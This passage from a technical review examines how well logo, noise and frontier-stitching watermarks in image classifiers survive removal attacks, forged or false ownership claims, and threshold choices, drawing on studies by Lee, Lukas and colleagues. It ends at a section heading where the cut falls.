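IBM had tested the logo and noise marks against only two of these attacks, fine-tuning and pruning. Le Merrer and colleagues had also tested frontier stitching against only two, pruning and a form of overwriting. Lee and colleagues report that each of the eleven watermarks failed against at least two of the six attacks, even when the attacker used no knowledge of the watermarking method.

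Before the attacks, all three marks had a watermark accuracy of at least 99% on every dataset. Their low scores afterward therefore reflect the attacks, unlike some of the low scores in Sun and colleagues' test.

### Fine-tuning with and without knowledge of the method

The adaptive attacker has the stolen model, half of the dataset's test images and a description of the watermarking method, but not the key. For CIFAR-10, half of the test set is 5,000 images, a tenth as many as the owner trained on. The table shows the watermark accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and after the adaptive attack.

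| Mark | Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | Ordinary | 57% | 0.4% | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| Logo | Adaptive | 40% | 54% | 27% | 0% | 75% |
| Noise | Ordinary | 6% | 84% | 99% | 0.4% | 94% |
| Noise | Adaptive | 0.4% | 6% | 4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Frontier stitching | Ordinary | 35% | 79% | 24% | 66% | 13% |
| Frontier stitching | Adaptive | 14% | 8% | 12% | 6% | 2% |

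After ordinary fine-tuning, no watermark is best on every dataset. The logo scores highest on MNIST, noise on GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and frontier stitching on TinyImageNet. Noise either survives almost intact or almost disappears, depending on the dataset, so it would look very robust in a study that used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but useless in one that used only MNIST and TinyImageNet.

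Each figure also comes from a single marked model, so a different key might have done better or worse. Namba and Sakuma's five logos on CIFAR-10 fared very differently from one another under cleaning. Small differences between cells, such as 25% and 27%, therefore mean little.

The same percentage also means different things for different datasets and marks. The logo's 13% on CIFAR-100 is thirteen times what random answers would give, while its 25% on CIFAR-10 is only two and a half times. The owner might therefore have a stronger claim on CIFAR-100, despite the lower score.

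Le Merrer and colleagues' test for frontier stitching allows at most 41 errors in 100 requests, so a model needs at least 59 matches to pass. After ordinary fine-tuning, only the GTSRB and TinyImageNet models would pass. The other three match less than half the time, so the owner could not tell them from unmarked models.

### What the attacker gains from knowing the method

Ordinary fine-tuning uses images without logos, noise or adversarial changes, so it doesn't directly train the model against the key labels. The mark fades only if the weights it depends on happen to change. An attacker who knows the method can make images of the same kind as the key and train the model to give them different labels from those the owner intended. How well this works depends on how closely the imitations resemble the real key.

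An attacker can easily imitate Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the noise watermark fell from 99% after ordinary fine-tuning to 4% after the adaptive attack, and on CIFAR-100 from 94% to 10%. If the networks had learned one fixed pattern, training on an attacker's unrelated noise should have left the watermark mostly intact. The drop suggests that they had learned something broader, such as graininess in general, though the adaptive training may also have damaged a response to one fixed pattern.

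Frontier stitching gives the attacker an even better source of imitations, because the key images lie near the decision boundary and an attacker with the stolen weights can compute other images near it. Le Merrer and colleagues tested overwriting with such images and their correct labels, and the marked models still classified between 63 and 82 of 100 key images correctly on average. After Lee and colleagues' adaptive attack, marked models classified only between 2% and 14% correctly. The networks and datasets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the damage depends heavily on the labels the attacker uses, not just on the new images.

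Such low scores could reveal the attack. If an unmarked model had an independent 50% chance of classifying each key image correctly, it would get 14 or fewer out of 100 right less than once in a trillion cases. An owner could then treat a very low score as a sign of tampering. But unmarked models can also score well below 50% on a strongly perturbed key, so the owner would first have to measure their scores on that key.

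A thief who knows the method can also better judge whether an attack has worked. Even without the key, the thief can put a similar watermark into another model, attack that model, and check how much of the watermark survives. This test is only a rough guide because results vary so much from key to key, but it removes some of the uncertainty that was supposed to protect the owner.

#### Why the logo sometimes does better

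On GTSRB, the logo kept 54% after the adaptive attack and 0.4% after the ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, it kept 75% and 13%. It seems odd that the attack was less effective when the attacker knew more.

This is partly because the attacker knows there is a logo but not which one. If the owner stamped the word "TEST" in grey in one corner, a model trained to ignore a red star in another corner may still respond to "TEST" as before. The inventors' claim that nobody can guess the logo holds up fairly well here.

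That explains why the adaptive attack is weak, but not why it is weaker than fine-tuning that ignores the method. The most likely reason is that the two attacks are separate training runs on different mixtures of images. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no stamped pictures, so the filters that respond to letters can drift as the weights change. If the attacker's data include other logos, training favors keeping filters for printed shapes, and the owner's label may survive along with them. One could test this by fine-tuning the same marked model twice with identical settings, once with the imitations and once without. The effect would not appear on every dataset, since the logo did slightly worse under the adaptive attack on MNIST and left no trace on TinyImageNet under either attack.

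An attacker who knows the watermarking method can still use the ordinary attack, so the lower of a mark's two scores is a fair measure of what it can withstand. For the logo, this gives 40% on MNIST, 0.4% on GTSRB, 25% on CIFAR-10, 0% on TinyImageNet and 13% on CIFAR-100. The scores of 54% and 75% show that one attack was a poor choice against logos, but they don't assure an owner that the mark would survive simple fine-tuning by a thief. For noise and frontier stitching, the adaptive score is never higher than the ordinary one, so the lower scores are the adaptive ones already in the table.

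How many of these results count as losses depends on the decision threshold. Chen and colleagues required 80%, and at that level the adaptive attack defeats the logo on all five datasets. At 20%, the owner would still recognise four of the five models by the logo. Noise and frontier stitching fail on all five datasets at either threshold. Lee and colleagues conclude that their adaptive attacks break all eleven watermarks. For the logo, this is true only if the threshold is demanding or if a watermark counts as broken when it fails on some of the datasets.

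### Recognising key images on arrival

An operator can also look for key images among the incoming queries without changing the stolen weights. Namba and Sakuma's detector needs no knowledge of the watermark. An adaptive attacker can do more, because someone who knows the method has examples of what to look for.

The three marks differ here much as they do under fine-tuning. A detector trained on one sample of noise should recognise another. For frontier stitching, the attacker can compute examples from the stolen model. For the logo, the operator has to detect any unfamiliar lettering or symbols, which is harder on traffic signs than on photographs of animals because many signs already carry numbers or symbols.

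After flagging a query, the operator still has to answer it. For a logo or noise image, the correct label is enough to make the owner count a miss, and an honest customer whose picture was flagged by mistake would still get a sensible answer. For a frontier stitching image, the correct label is the key label, so the operator has to return a wrong answer on purpose. If the detector flags 5% of ordinary queries by mistake, that policy can lower the service's accuracy by up to five percentage points. This defence therefore reduces accuracy more against frontier stitching, though an operator with a very precise detector could still use it.

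Lee and colleagues ask researchers to test new watermarks against all known attacks and against adaptive ones. They describe the result as an upper bound on robustness, since stronger attacks found later may lower the estimate but cannot raise it. The lower-score rule follows from the same reasoning, and it means that researchers should run adaptive attacks in addition to the ordinary ones.

### Forged keys and the unmarked original

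A thief who cannot remove a watermark can instead forge a key from the stolen model's outputs. The thief and the owner then both have a key with a high score.

*MeMark* (2026) illustrates how much freedom this leaves a forger. It proposes a watermark that hides 32 bits in the internal states of spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. A claimant who could search for a suitable input, but had to accept the positions and bit values as given, matched 18 of the 32 bits, little better than the 16 expected from guessing. A claimant who could also choose the positions and values after looking at the model matched all 32 without changing any weights. For a key read from the model's outputs, the same added freedom raised the score from 16 to 32.

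A forger has even more freedom with an image classifier than with those 32 bits, because a key can pair any picture with any label. Adi and colleagues' time-stamped commitment settles an ownership dispute if the owner made it before the theft.

Lee and colleagues offer a test that does not depend on dates. A judge can ask both parties for an unmarked version of the disputed model and try the keys on it. The real owner can supply the classifier from before it was marked, but the thief has only had the marked copy, so any "unmarked" original they present should still match the owner's key. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same argument to language models. The thief may reconstruct a supposed original from the stolen weights by removing their own mark, but the owner's mark remains detectable in it.

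The argument is sound as long as the thief cannot remove the owner's mark, but Lee and colleagues' own experiments cast doubt on that. After the adaptive attack, the noise watermark on CIFAR-10 scores 4%, so a thief could present that model as an unmarked original. A judge would then have to compare the weights of the two supposed originals, or the training records, to find out which came first.

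An honest owner may also have no unmarked model to show a judge. Frontier stitching starts from a finished, unmarked classifier, so the owner only has to keep a copy. An owner who mixed logo or noise images into the training data from the start never had an unmarked version. They could train a second network without the key, but its weights would be different, and a judge might reasonably doubt that it proves anything about the disputed model. Owners who use logo or noise marks should either finish an unmarked model first or save a dated record of the training.

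#### A second key in the stolen model

Instead of finding a key, the thief can train one into the model. The stolen copy then carries both marks, but the owner has the stronger claim because the thief's key doesn't work on the owner's copy. The owner loses this advantage if the second round of training erases the first mark. Overwriting therefore matters even when the thief doesn't claim ownership, because the owner's key no longer works on the stolen copy.

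*DeepTracer* (2025) tested its watermark against a thief who combines a second mark with model extraction. The thief had the victim's training data and used 20% of it to embed a counterfeit mark and the other 80% as extraction queries. In the final models, the owner's mark scored 100% on Fashion-MNIST, 95.15% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CIFAR-100. The counterfeit scored 11.16%, 9.79% and 0.89%, close to the 10%, 10% and 1% expected from random answers.

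The thief thus ended up with a model that proved the owner's case, but the owner's mark in this test was designed to survive extraction. With a logo, noise or frontier stitching mark, extraction might erase both keys, and neither party could then use the copy's answers to claim it.

### False claims against honest developers

A time stamp stops a thief who forges a key after the theft, but not an accuser who prepares a misleading key in advance and waits for somebody else to train a similar model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* studies this accuser, who does not know the future victim's weights or network design. The accuser has only data of the same kind as the victim's and enough computing power to train some models.

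The accuser relies on the transfer of adversarial examples between models. They train their own classifier and register a key of perturbed pictures and wrong labels with a valid time stamp. They choose pictures that many independent models will also mislabel in the same way, whereas an honest owner chooses a key that only marked models match. The accusation can then succeed against a developer who has never seen the accuser's model.

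The researchers tried this with 100 key images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. They used several decision thresholds. The strict threshold is the lowest score among models extracted from the marked model, so it catches all of those copies. The mixed threshold averages the scores of such copies and of independent models, and the researchers consider it the most sensible choice in practice. The table covers the hardest case for the accuser, in which the two parties use different networks and different training images. The keys with individual labels follow the rules for Adi and colleagues' watermark. Those with one shared label follow the rules for the entangled watermark EWE, whose key images carry a small stamp, like the logo watermark's.

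| Victim's dataset | Key labels | Mixed threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Individual | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | One shared label | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Individual | 23.5% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | One shared label | 37.5% | 63.0% | 87.6% |

In every row, the innocent model passes even the strict threshold. The accuser does not need a particularly good model. On CIFAR-10, one with 75.0% accuracy was enough to beat the mixed thresholds against a victim with 86.3%. The attack takes little more than three hours, apart from training the accuser's own classifier. Training ten helper models took about 18 minutes each on a single graphics processor, and making the key took about 14 minutes.

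The researchers also made a key against Amazon's face analysis service, Rekognition, using a model trained on the public face dataset CelebA. The service matched 68.4% of the key, above the strict threshold of 59.0% for keys with individual labels. Only two labels were possible, so the score is less striking than a similar one on CIFAR-10 would be, but a judge applying the rule would still have ruled against Amazon.

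#### How the three marks are exposed

The study includes the IBM watermarks in its general account and argues that an accuser can attack them the same way as Adi and colleagues' mark, but does not test them separately. Their rules differ in ways that matter to a judge.

Every image in a logo key should be an ordinary photograph with the same symbol added and nothing else changed. If the accuser has to supply the original photographs, a judge can subtract them from the key images and see whether anything remains outside the symbol. A false key that depends on small changes across the whole picture would fail this inspection. The accuser could confine the changes to the logo's area and call the result an abstract symbol, but would then have far fewer pixels to change and would need the same symbol to work on every photograph.

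A dishonest accuser can disguise a forgery much more easily as noise. A change of 16 out of 255 is about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, smaller than typical changes in a noise watermark with σ = 0.1. A judge looking at two grainy cars could not tell whether the grain came from a random number generator or was calculated against a classifier. A statistical test might reveal the difference, but it would be safer to require owners to generate their noise from a registered random seed, so that anybody can regenerate it.

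*ChainMarks* (2025) applies a related idea to the key. The owner registers a seed, and a one-way cryptographic function turns it into a chain of key images. An accuser cannot easily adjust an image to suit a classifier, because each image has to follow from the one before it. The accuser could still try many seeds and keep one that happens to match, so the check also has to limit the probability of a chance match.

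Frontier stitching is the most exposed of the three to false ownership claims, because the accuser can register easy pictures with their correct labels. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* makes this point without an experiment, which is hardly necessary here.

Research on other ways of identifying models has found the same problem. *FIT-Print* (2025) examined fingerprinting, in which the owner records a model's existing peculiarities instead of training a mark into it. In false-claim attacks on three such methods, independent models appeared about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. *SWAP* (2025), which protects the learned prompts of image and text models, lists false claims alongside fine-tuning and pruning among the attacks a watermark must withstand.

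### What a judge can check

Lee and colleagues' request for an unmarked model also helps against false claims, though for a different reason than in a dispute with a thief. Here both parties can produce one, since both trained their own classifiers. An honest wrong-label key should score high on the accuser's marked model and low on their unmarked one. A false key works without embedding, so the accuser's unmarked model will probably score high on it too. That would show that a high score on this key doesn't indicate a watermark.

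An accuser who anticipates the test can train the supposedly unmarked model to resist the key, so that it fails as a genuine original would. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* describes this tactic for a similar check on another watermark. A judge should therefore not rely only on models that the accuser supplies.

The researchers recommend that the judge train several independent models and try the key on them. If all of them test as stolen, the judge can reject the key. This works against all three marks, and it also catches easy frontier stitching keys with correct labels. An accuser who can bring many disputes could learn how the judge's models behave and make a key that doesn't flag them, so the researchers suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

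Having the judge choose the key before the owner releases the model would be safer still. The judge would assign a symbol and a target class for a logo, or a random seed for noise. Frontier stitching takes more work because the key images depend on the classifier, so the owner has to hand over the model first. But every owner would have to deal with the judge before every release, although few models will ever be in dispute.

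A more technical proposal is to have the accuser prove cryptographically that they followed the rules when making the key. The researchers reject it for watermarks because such a proof can confirm that the accuser trained a model on certain pictures, but not that they picked those pictures honestly.

Developers can also protect themselves with adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this lowered the innocent model's score on a false key from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered test accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. The score of 32.5% is still above the mixed threshold of 29.0% for Adi and colleagues' watermark, so the developer would win only under the strict threshold. Adversarial training would make the developer more vulnerable to a frontier stitching claim.

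Time stamps are still necessary in every case. Without them, an accuser can wait until the victim's model is online and fit the key to that one model. The judge's independent models may then not match the key, so checking it against them would not expose the false claim. According to the same study, none of the models in use at the time had such a stamp, so an owner relying on any of the three marks would have had to start registering keys before any dispute over theft.

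## Eleven watermarks with measured thresholds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A judge can use independent models to reject a false claim, and an honest owner can use them to set a decision threshold. Lukas and colleagues criticize the papers they surveyed for giving no method for deriving this threshold, although Le Merrer and colleagues' coin-toss rule is arguably one. Lukas's group therefore measured how well unmarked models score on each kind of key, then tested eleven watermarks against a large set of removal attacks, drawn from a survey of 29 methods.

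The eleven include the three IBM marks, frontier stitching, Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures and the entangled watermark EWE. To check three of the others, the owner needs access to the suspect model's internals, because two are stored in its weights and one in its hidden-layer activations. The marked models were a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. These designs had test accuracies of 94.20% and 75.48%, respectively, and both are much stronger than the classifiers in IBM's own tests. The code is hosted by dnn-security as the Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox.

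### How unmarked models score

For each watermark, the researchers generated 100 random keys of 100 images. They tried every key on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models, which gives 3,000 and 2,000 scores. They fitted a normal distribution to the scores and set the threshold at the level that an unmarked model should reach only 5% of the time. The table also lists the smallest number of matches that passes each threshold.

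| Mark | CIFAR-10 threshold | Matches needed, of 100 | ImageNet threshold | Matches needed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 0.0717 | 8 | 0.0018 | 1 |
| Noise | 0.4867 | 49 | 0.0229 | 3 |
| Frontier stitching | 0.5330 | 54 | 0.7164 | 72 |
| Abstract pictures | 0.1504 | 16 | 0.0066 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10, a surrogate model that matches 30 of 100 key images would thus count as marked if the key used a logo, but as unmarked if it used noise or frontier stitching. Chen and colleagues' single threshold of 80% was far too strict for the logo. It was also stricter than necessary for a 5% error rate with noise and frontier stitching, but by a smaller margin.

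The abstract pictures have random labels, so the measured thresholds can be checked against chance. An unmarked ten-class model should match about 10 of 100 labels, with a standard deviation of 3. The top 5% of a normal distribution begins at 10 + 1.645 × 3 = 14.9, and the measured threshold is 15.0. (An exact binomial calculation requires 16 matches, because 15 or more happen about 7% of the time.) With 1,000 classes, the normal formula gives 0.62 matches, and the measured threshold is 0.66.

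Such fractional thresholds cause trouble on ImageNet. A model can't match 0.66 of an image, so one match is enough to pass. An unmarked model that guesses at random gets at least one of 100 labels right 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended rate. Requiring two matches would reduce this to about 0.5%, and a marked model that matches nearly all of the key would still pass.

#### Why the logo's threshold is so low

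The logo's threshold is below the one for random labels on both datasets because an unmarked model can usually still recognize the subject of the picture. Lukas and colleagues used a white square in the top left corner, covering 6% or 25% of a CIFAR-10 picture and 2% or 33% of an ImageNet picture, depending on the setting. For the marks they embedded, they paired the classes cat and dog on CIFAR-10, and tiger shark and stingray on ImageNet.

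Classifiers confuse cats with dogs unusually often. If the keys used to measure the threshold relied on that pair, an owner who relabelled automobiles as frogs might need fewer than eight matches. A larger square hides more of the animal, which should also affect an unmarked model's score. The researchers found that the threshold changed with the settings for the logo, noise and frontier stitching watermarks, and their table gives the highest threshold for each.

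#### Why noise needs 49 matches

The noise watermark also has one target label for the whole key, but its threshold on CIFAR-10 is almost seven times the logo's. The noise was very strong, with a standard deviation of 0.4 or 1.0 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and the researchers clipped any value outside this range to 0 or 1. At 0.4, a mid-grey pixel value turns fully dark or fully bright about 21% of the time. At 1.0, this happens about 62% of the time, and very little of the cat is left.

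An unmarked model may then give nearly every key image the same answer, so the matches are not independent. Suppose that an unmarked model still matches 10% of noise keys on average. A threshold of 48.7% then implies a standard deviation of

(0.487 − 0.1) / 1.645 = 0.235

or 23.5 images, compared with 3 for independent guesses. If the model gave every image in a key the same answer, its score would be either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 30 images. The measured spread is much closer to this extreme. By the same arithmetic, 100 noise images provide about as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

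*ChainMarks* shows that a network can classify noise very unevenly. A CIFAR-10 network given 10 million random images assigned 99.6% of them to one class and none to five of the ten classes. On CIFAR-100, the most common class received 94.3% of the images, and 49 classes received none. These images were pure noise, whereas a noise key starts from photographs, so the imbalance should be somewhat weaker for a real key.

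This also casts doubt on the normal distribution used to set the threshold. If an unmarked model gives all noisy pictures the same answer, and the owner draws the key's target label at random from ten classes, the score is 100% one time in ten and 0% otherwise. Fitting a normal distribution to these scores gives a threshold of 59%, but the model passes 10% of the time, twice as often as intended, and raising the threshold doesn't help. The actual keys were probably less extreme, but the researchers could have avoided the problem by reading the 5% level directly from their 3,000 scores.

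An owner can do better than this average over random keys by trying their own noise key on several unmarked models and choosing a target label that none of them favours. Different networks may favour different classes, so the models tested should include several designs. Giving the noise images many different labels is safer still. *ChainMarks* calculates that, with labels spread evenly over the ten classes, random images match 12 or more of 100 labels only 0.15% of the time.

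On ImageNet, the noise threshold falls to 0.0229 because, with 1,000 classes, the class a network predicts most often for noise is rarely the target. The threshold is still more than three times the one for abstract pictures, so the noise images are not independent on ImageNet either.

### The coin toss fails on ImageNet

Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gets each frontier stitching image right half the time, which gives a threshold of 0.58 under the normal formula. The measured threshold on CIFAR-10 is lower, at 0.533, so their rule was slightly stricter than necessary there. If the answers are independent, unmarked models get about 45% of the images right on average.

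The ImageNet threshold of 0.716 does not fit the assumption that unmarked models' answers behave like coin tosses. If the answers are independent, the threshold implies that unmarked models get about 64% of the key right on average, and the rule of at most 41 errors would wrongly flag about 86% of them. If the average is instead one half, the scores would have to vary 2.6 times as much as coin tosses, and the rule would wrongly flag about 26%. Both rates are far above the 4.4% expected under the assumption.

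A wide spread is plausible because the ImageNet models are stock networks from the public library torchvision, ranging from the small SqueezeNet and the old AlexNet to a 152-layer ResNet. Most differ in design from the marked ResNet-50. Adversarial examples often transfer less well between designs, as in Le Merrer and colleagues' false positives with the IRNN, so the better networks on the list may recognise many of the perturbed pictures.

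Lukas and colleagues varied the perturbation strength ε between 0.1 and 0.25. Their table reports the highest threshold among these settings, so the ImageNet threshold of 0.716 may apply only to a weak perturbation. Le Merrer and colleagues had recommended a large ε to avoid false positives. A more strongly perturbed key could have a lower threshold on ImageNet, but an owner would have to measure it.

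#### Adversarially trained models are missing

Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training can raise an unmarked model's score on a frontier stitching key, but their ImageNet threshold does not account for this, because the stock networks had ordinary training. They don't describe the 30 CIFAR-10 models, and nothing suggests that any were adversarially trained. Both thresholds for frontier stitching are therefore safe only for accusing developers who use ordinary training.

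*Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Lukas, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the watermark study, reports an experiment that gives some idea of the possible effect. The experiment used a fingerprint made of conferrable adversarial examples, inputs to which a model and its copies are expected to give the same wrong labels. Copies made with adversarial training at ε = 0.025 returned 15% of those labels, below the threshold of 75%. Their test accuracy was 89.75%, slightly above the original model's 89.30%.

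So even models trained on the owner's answers stopped making most of the expected mistakes, and they lost no accuracy. An adversarially trained model that avoids such mistakes would often give the correct answer, which is the key label in frontier stitching. But the perturbations in the fingerprint were a quarter to a tenth as strong as those in the stitched keys, so the experiment does not show how high an innocent model would score on a key at ε = 0.1 or 0.25.

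### Putting the scores on one scale

To plot marks with different thresholds on the same graph, Lukas and colleagues rescale every watermark accuracy so that the threshold always lands on 0.5 and a perfect score stays at 1. With x for the raw accuracy and θ for the threshold, their formula simplifies to

S = max(0, 1 − 0.5·(1 − x)/(1 − θ))

If a surrogate model on ImageNet still matches 80% of its key, its rescaled score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2/0.284 = 0.65 for frontier stitching (θ = 0.716) and 1 − 0.5 × 0.2/0.998 = 0.90 for the logo (θ = 0.002). The scores differ because 80% is only eight points above what an unmarked model might reach on a stitched key, but is overwhelming evidence on a logo key.

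Rescaled scores below the threshold can be misleading. A logo still scores 0.499 on ImageNet and 0.46 on CIFAR-10 after an attacker has erased it completely, so that no key image produces the planted answer. A stitched mark on ImageNet scores 0.12 when the surrogate matches half the key and zero when it matches 43%. On a graph, an erased logo therefore seems to have barely failed, while a stitched mark that scores about the same as an unmarked model seems to have failed badly.

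On CIFAR-10, the researchers place the logo among the three marks with the best combination of rescaled score and accuracy lost by the thief. All the marks in that comparison had been removed. The logo and EWE, another of the three, have the lowest thresholds on CIFAR-10, so their possible scores after complete removal are the highest. Their good position may come largely from the way scores are rescaled.

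### A game over settings

An attack or a watermark might fail only because the researchers chose poor settings for it. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried several settings for each and treated the choice as a game in which the attacker tries to maximize a payoff and the owner tries to minimize it. The payoff is the surrogate model's test accuracy if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails.

Here is an invented example for a logo on CIFAR-10, with payoffs in percent.

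| Owner's setting | Light attack | Heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small logo | 93 | 92 |
| Large logo | 0 | 91 |

The attacker can get at most 93 against a small logo and 91 against a large one, so the owner picks the large logo. This is the min-max choice, which minimizes the attacker's maximum. The attacker's best reply is the heavy attack.

The large logo and the heavy attack form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own setting. If the attacker switched to the light attack, their payoff would fall from 91 to 0. If the owner switched to the small logo, the attacker's payoff would rise to 92, which the owner does not want.

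If the 92 were 90 instead, the owner's worst cases would still be 93 and 91, so the min-max choice would still be the large logo and the attacker would still reply with the heavy attack. But the owner would now prefer the small logo against that attack, the attacker would then switch to the light attack, the owner would return to the large logo, and the cycle would repeat. No fixed pair of settings would be an equilibrium. In general, the min-max choice belongs to an equilibrium only if the owner's smallest worst case equals the highest payoff the attacker can guarantee with one fixed setting. Both are 91 in the first table, but after the change the attacker can guarantee only 90.

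Lukas and colleagues compute the min-max choice and call it a Nash equilibrium without checking that it is one. This has little effect on their verdicts, because they call a watermark robust if the owner has a setting against which every attack fails. Such a setting gives a row of zeros, which is always part of an equilibrium. If there is no such row, each of the owner's settings loses to at least one attack setting.

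The min-max calculation assumes a better-informed attacker than the study does. In the study, the attacker knows the method but not the owner's settings, whereas the calculation lets the attacker choose an attack based on those settings. In the example, an attacker who guessed wrong and used the light attack on the large logo would gain nothing. The attacker also can't check the result without the key, so the calculation is optimistic about what a thief can achieve, which makes it a cautious basis for an owner's decisions.

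### What counts as a removed mark

An attack succeeds if the watermark accuracy drops below the threshold and the surrogate model loses at most five percentage points of test accuracy. Five points is a generous allowance on CIFAR-10, where it would raise the error rate from about 6% to 11%. The best attack on each watermark lowered test accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it lowered test accuracy by at most three points for EWE and at most two for the others, including the logo, noise and frontier stitching watermarks.

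Attackers who altered the stolen weights had a third of the training images, and the owner had the rest. On CIFAR-10, the attackers' share was about 16,700 images, more than three times as many as Lee and colleagues gave their attackers. Attackers who used model extraction had all the training images but not the original labels, so they relied on the marked model's outputs.

The marks reduced the owner's test accuracy by about one point on both datasets. That is far less than the 14 points lost with frontier stitching in Chen and colleagues' re-test, which supports the view that training on the key alone caused most of that loss. Average accuracy can still hide serious damage to one class. The researchers noticed that a model carrying a logo sometimes unlearned a whole class, which lowers ImageNet accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

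Repeating the key images may be the cause. The researchers repeated them 1,000 times to speed up embedding on ImageNet, which produced 100,000 stamped images of tiger sharks labelled "stingray", while the owner's share of the dataset contains only about 850 ordinary tiger shark images. Training stopped early, so the model wasn't trained on every repetition, but it may still have learned that most tiger sharks are labelled "stingray". An owner should check the accuracy of the source class after embedding a logo.

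### Results for the three marks

The next table covers nine of the attacks. "Kept" means that the mark survived on both datasets.

| Attack | Logo | Noise | Frontier stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing of queries | Kept | Kept | Lost on CIFAR-10 |
| Regularisation | Lost on CIFAR-10 | Kept | Lost on CIFAR-10 |
| Neural Cleanse | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Feature permutation | Kept | Kept | Kept |
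| Weight shifting | Lost on CIFAR-10 | Kept | Lost on ImageNet |
| Knockoff Nets | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Retraining, same design | Lost on both | Lost on both | Lost on CIFAR-10 |
| Retraining, different design | Lost on both | Lost on both | Lost on CIFAR-10 |
| Transfer learning | Lost on both | Lost on CIFAR-10 | Lost on both |

Counting the entries would give a poor ranking. Some attacks are variants of one another. Feature permutation, which was designed against a mark in the hidden layers, reorders a network's units without changing its answers, so it cannot affect any mark that an owner checks through those answers. In the game, the owner also seems able to choose the best settings for each attack separately. A real owner has to choose one setting for all attacks, so there may be no single marked model that survived every attack its column lists as kept.

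#### Modified queries

Attacks on incoming queries often lowered watermark accuracy without removing the mark. None of them removed the logo, noise or frontier stitching watermark on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, smoothing and an autoencoder removed the noise watermark. The table shows the noise watermark as kept because it lists only Gaussian smoothing. The researchers also tried replacing each pixel with the mean or median of its neighbourhood.

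The Gaussian smoothing was also very weak. Its width was at most 0.3. If that is in pixels, a directly adjacent pixel has only 0.4% of the weight of the central one, so the blurred picture is almost identical to the original. Logos survived, as expected, but frontier stitching oddly did not on CIFAR-10. Its score may have been close to the threshold before the attack, or the width may be in other units.

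The logo's survival on CIFAR-10 is more consistent with the earlier autoencoder results than it seems. Namba and Sakuma's grey "TEST" logo fell to 6.9%, just below the 7.2% threshold used here, and Sun and colleagues' logo fell to 15%, which would pass. A white square covering a quarter of the picture is also harder to remove than four small letters. Lukas and colleagues did not try an autoencoder on ImageNet because they knew of none that rebuilt such large photographs well, so the ImageNet results cover only simpler changes such as blurring, compression and added noise.

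#### Altered weights

Regularisation pushes a stolen model's weights far from their original values, then retrains the model to recover accuracy. Shafieinejad and colleagues introduced it as an attack on backdoor watermarks. Here it removed the logo watermark on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, and it did not remove the noise watermark on either dataset. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a suspected backdoor pattern and trains the model to ignore it, removed none of the three marks. Lukas and colleagues conclude that an attack designed for one category of watermark may not work on marks in that category.

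Noise survived all four attacks on the weights in the table, but the researchers report that attacks of this kind removed every watermark on both datasets except EWE on ImageNet. Some attack outside the table must therefore have removed the noise watermark on each dataset and the logo watermark on ImageNet. Besides the four in the table, the group includes fine-tuning, pruning combined with fine-tuning, adversarial training and overwriting.

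Lee and colleagues had shown how quickly the noise watermark disappears when an attacker fine-tunes against imitation noise. Lukas and colleagues designed weight shifting to attack marks stored in the weights. It moves a network's filters and then repairs its accuracy. They designed no comparable attack for the noise watermark, so it may look stronger here partly because nobody tried to exploit its particular weakness.

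#### Model extraction

In retraining, the thief trains a new network from scratch on the marked model's class probabilities. This removed the logo and noise marks on both datasets, whether or not the new network had the same design. This is probably because the thief's images contain no squares or strong noise, so the marked model's answers reveal little about how it treats images that do.

Frontier stitching also failed on CIFAR-10 but survived both kinds of retraining on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is unexpected, because the narrow bulges around a stitched key should hardly affect the answers to ordinary images. Class probabilities carry more information than labels, and with more than a million images they may reveal something about the boundary. The surrogates may also have matched 72 images for reasons unrelated to the mark. The surrogate with a different design was a DenseNet-121,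 and the researchers also had a stock DenseNet-121 among their unmarked ImageNet models. Comparing the two networks on the same key would show how much the surrogate had inherited.

Transfer learning starts with a network already trained on other photographs, here the large Open Images collection, and trains it further on the marked model's answers. It removed the logo and frontier stitching watermarks on both datasets and the noise watermark on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues suggest that it works well because the new network keeps its old filters for simple visual features, so a watermark that depends on such features is less likely to carry over.

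By that reasoning, noise should be especially vulnerable, since a network can detect grain with simple filters. Yet on ImageNet, noise survived transfer learning but not retraining. The low threshold may explain this. Only three matches out of 100 are needed, and networks tend to put very noisy images in a few classes, so the surrogate could have labeled a few noisy sharks "stingray" without having learned this from the marked model. None of the unmarked models started from the Open Images network. An unmarked control that did would test this explanation, and without one, the survival is weak evidence that noise resists transfer learning.

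Knockoff Nets also trains a new network on the marked model's answers, but with images from a different collection. All three marks survived on CIFAR-10. They also count as surviving on ImageNet, but there the attack failed regardless of the marks because the researchers could not train an accurate surrogate this way. A thief therefore needs images similar to the owner's. Lukas found the same limit with the conferrable fingerprint. Transfer learning removed it when the thief used CIFAR-10 images but not when the thief used CINIC, a similar collection.

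### One attack for every mark

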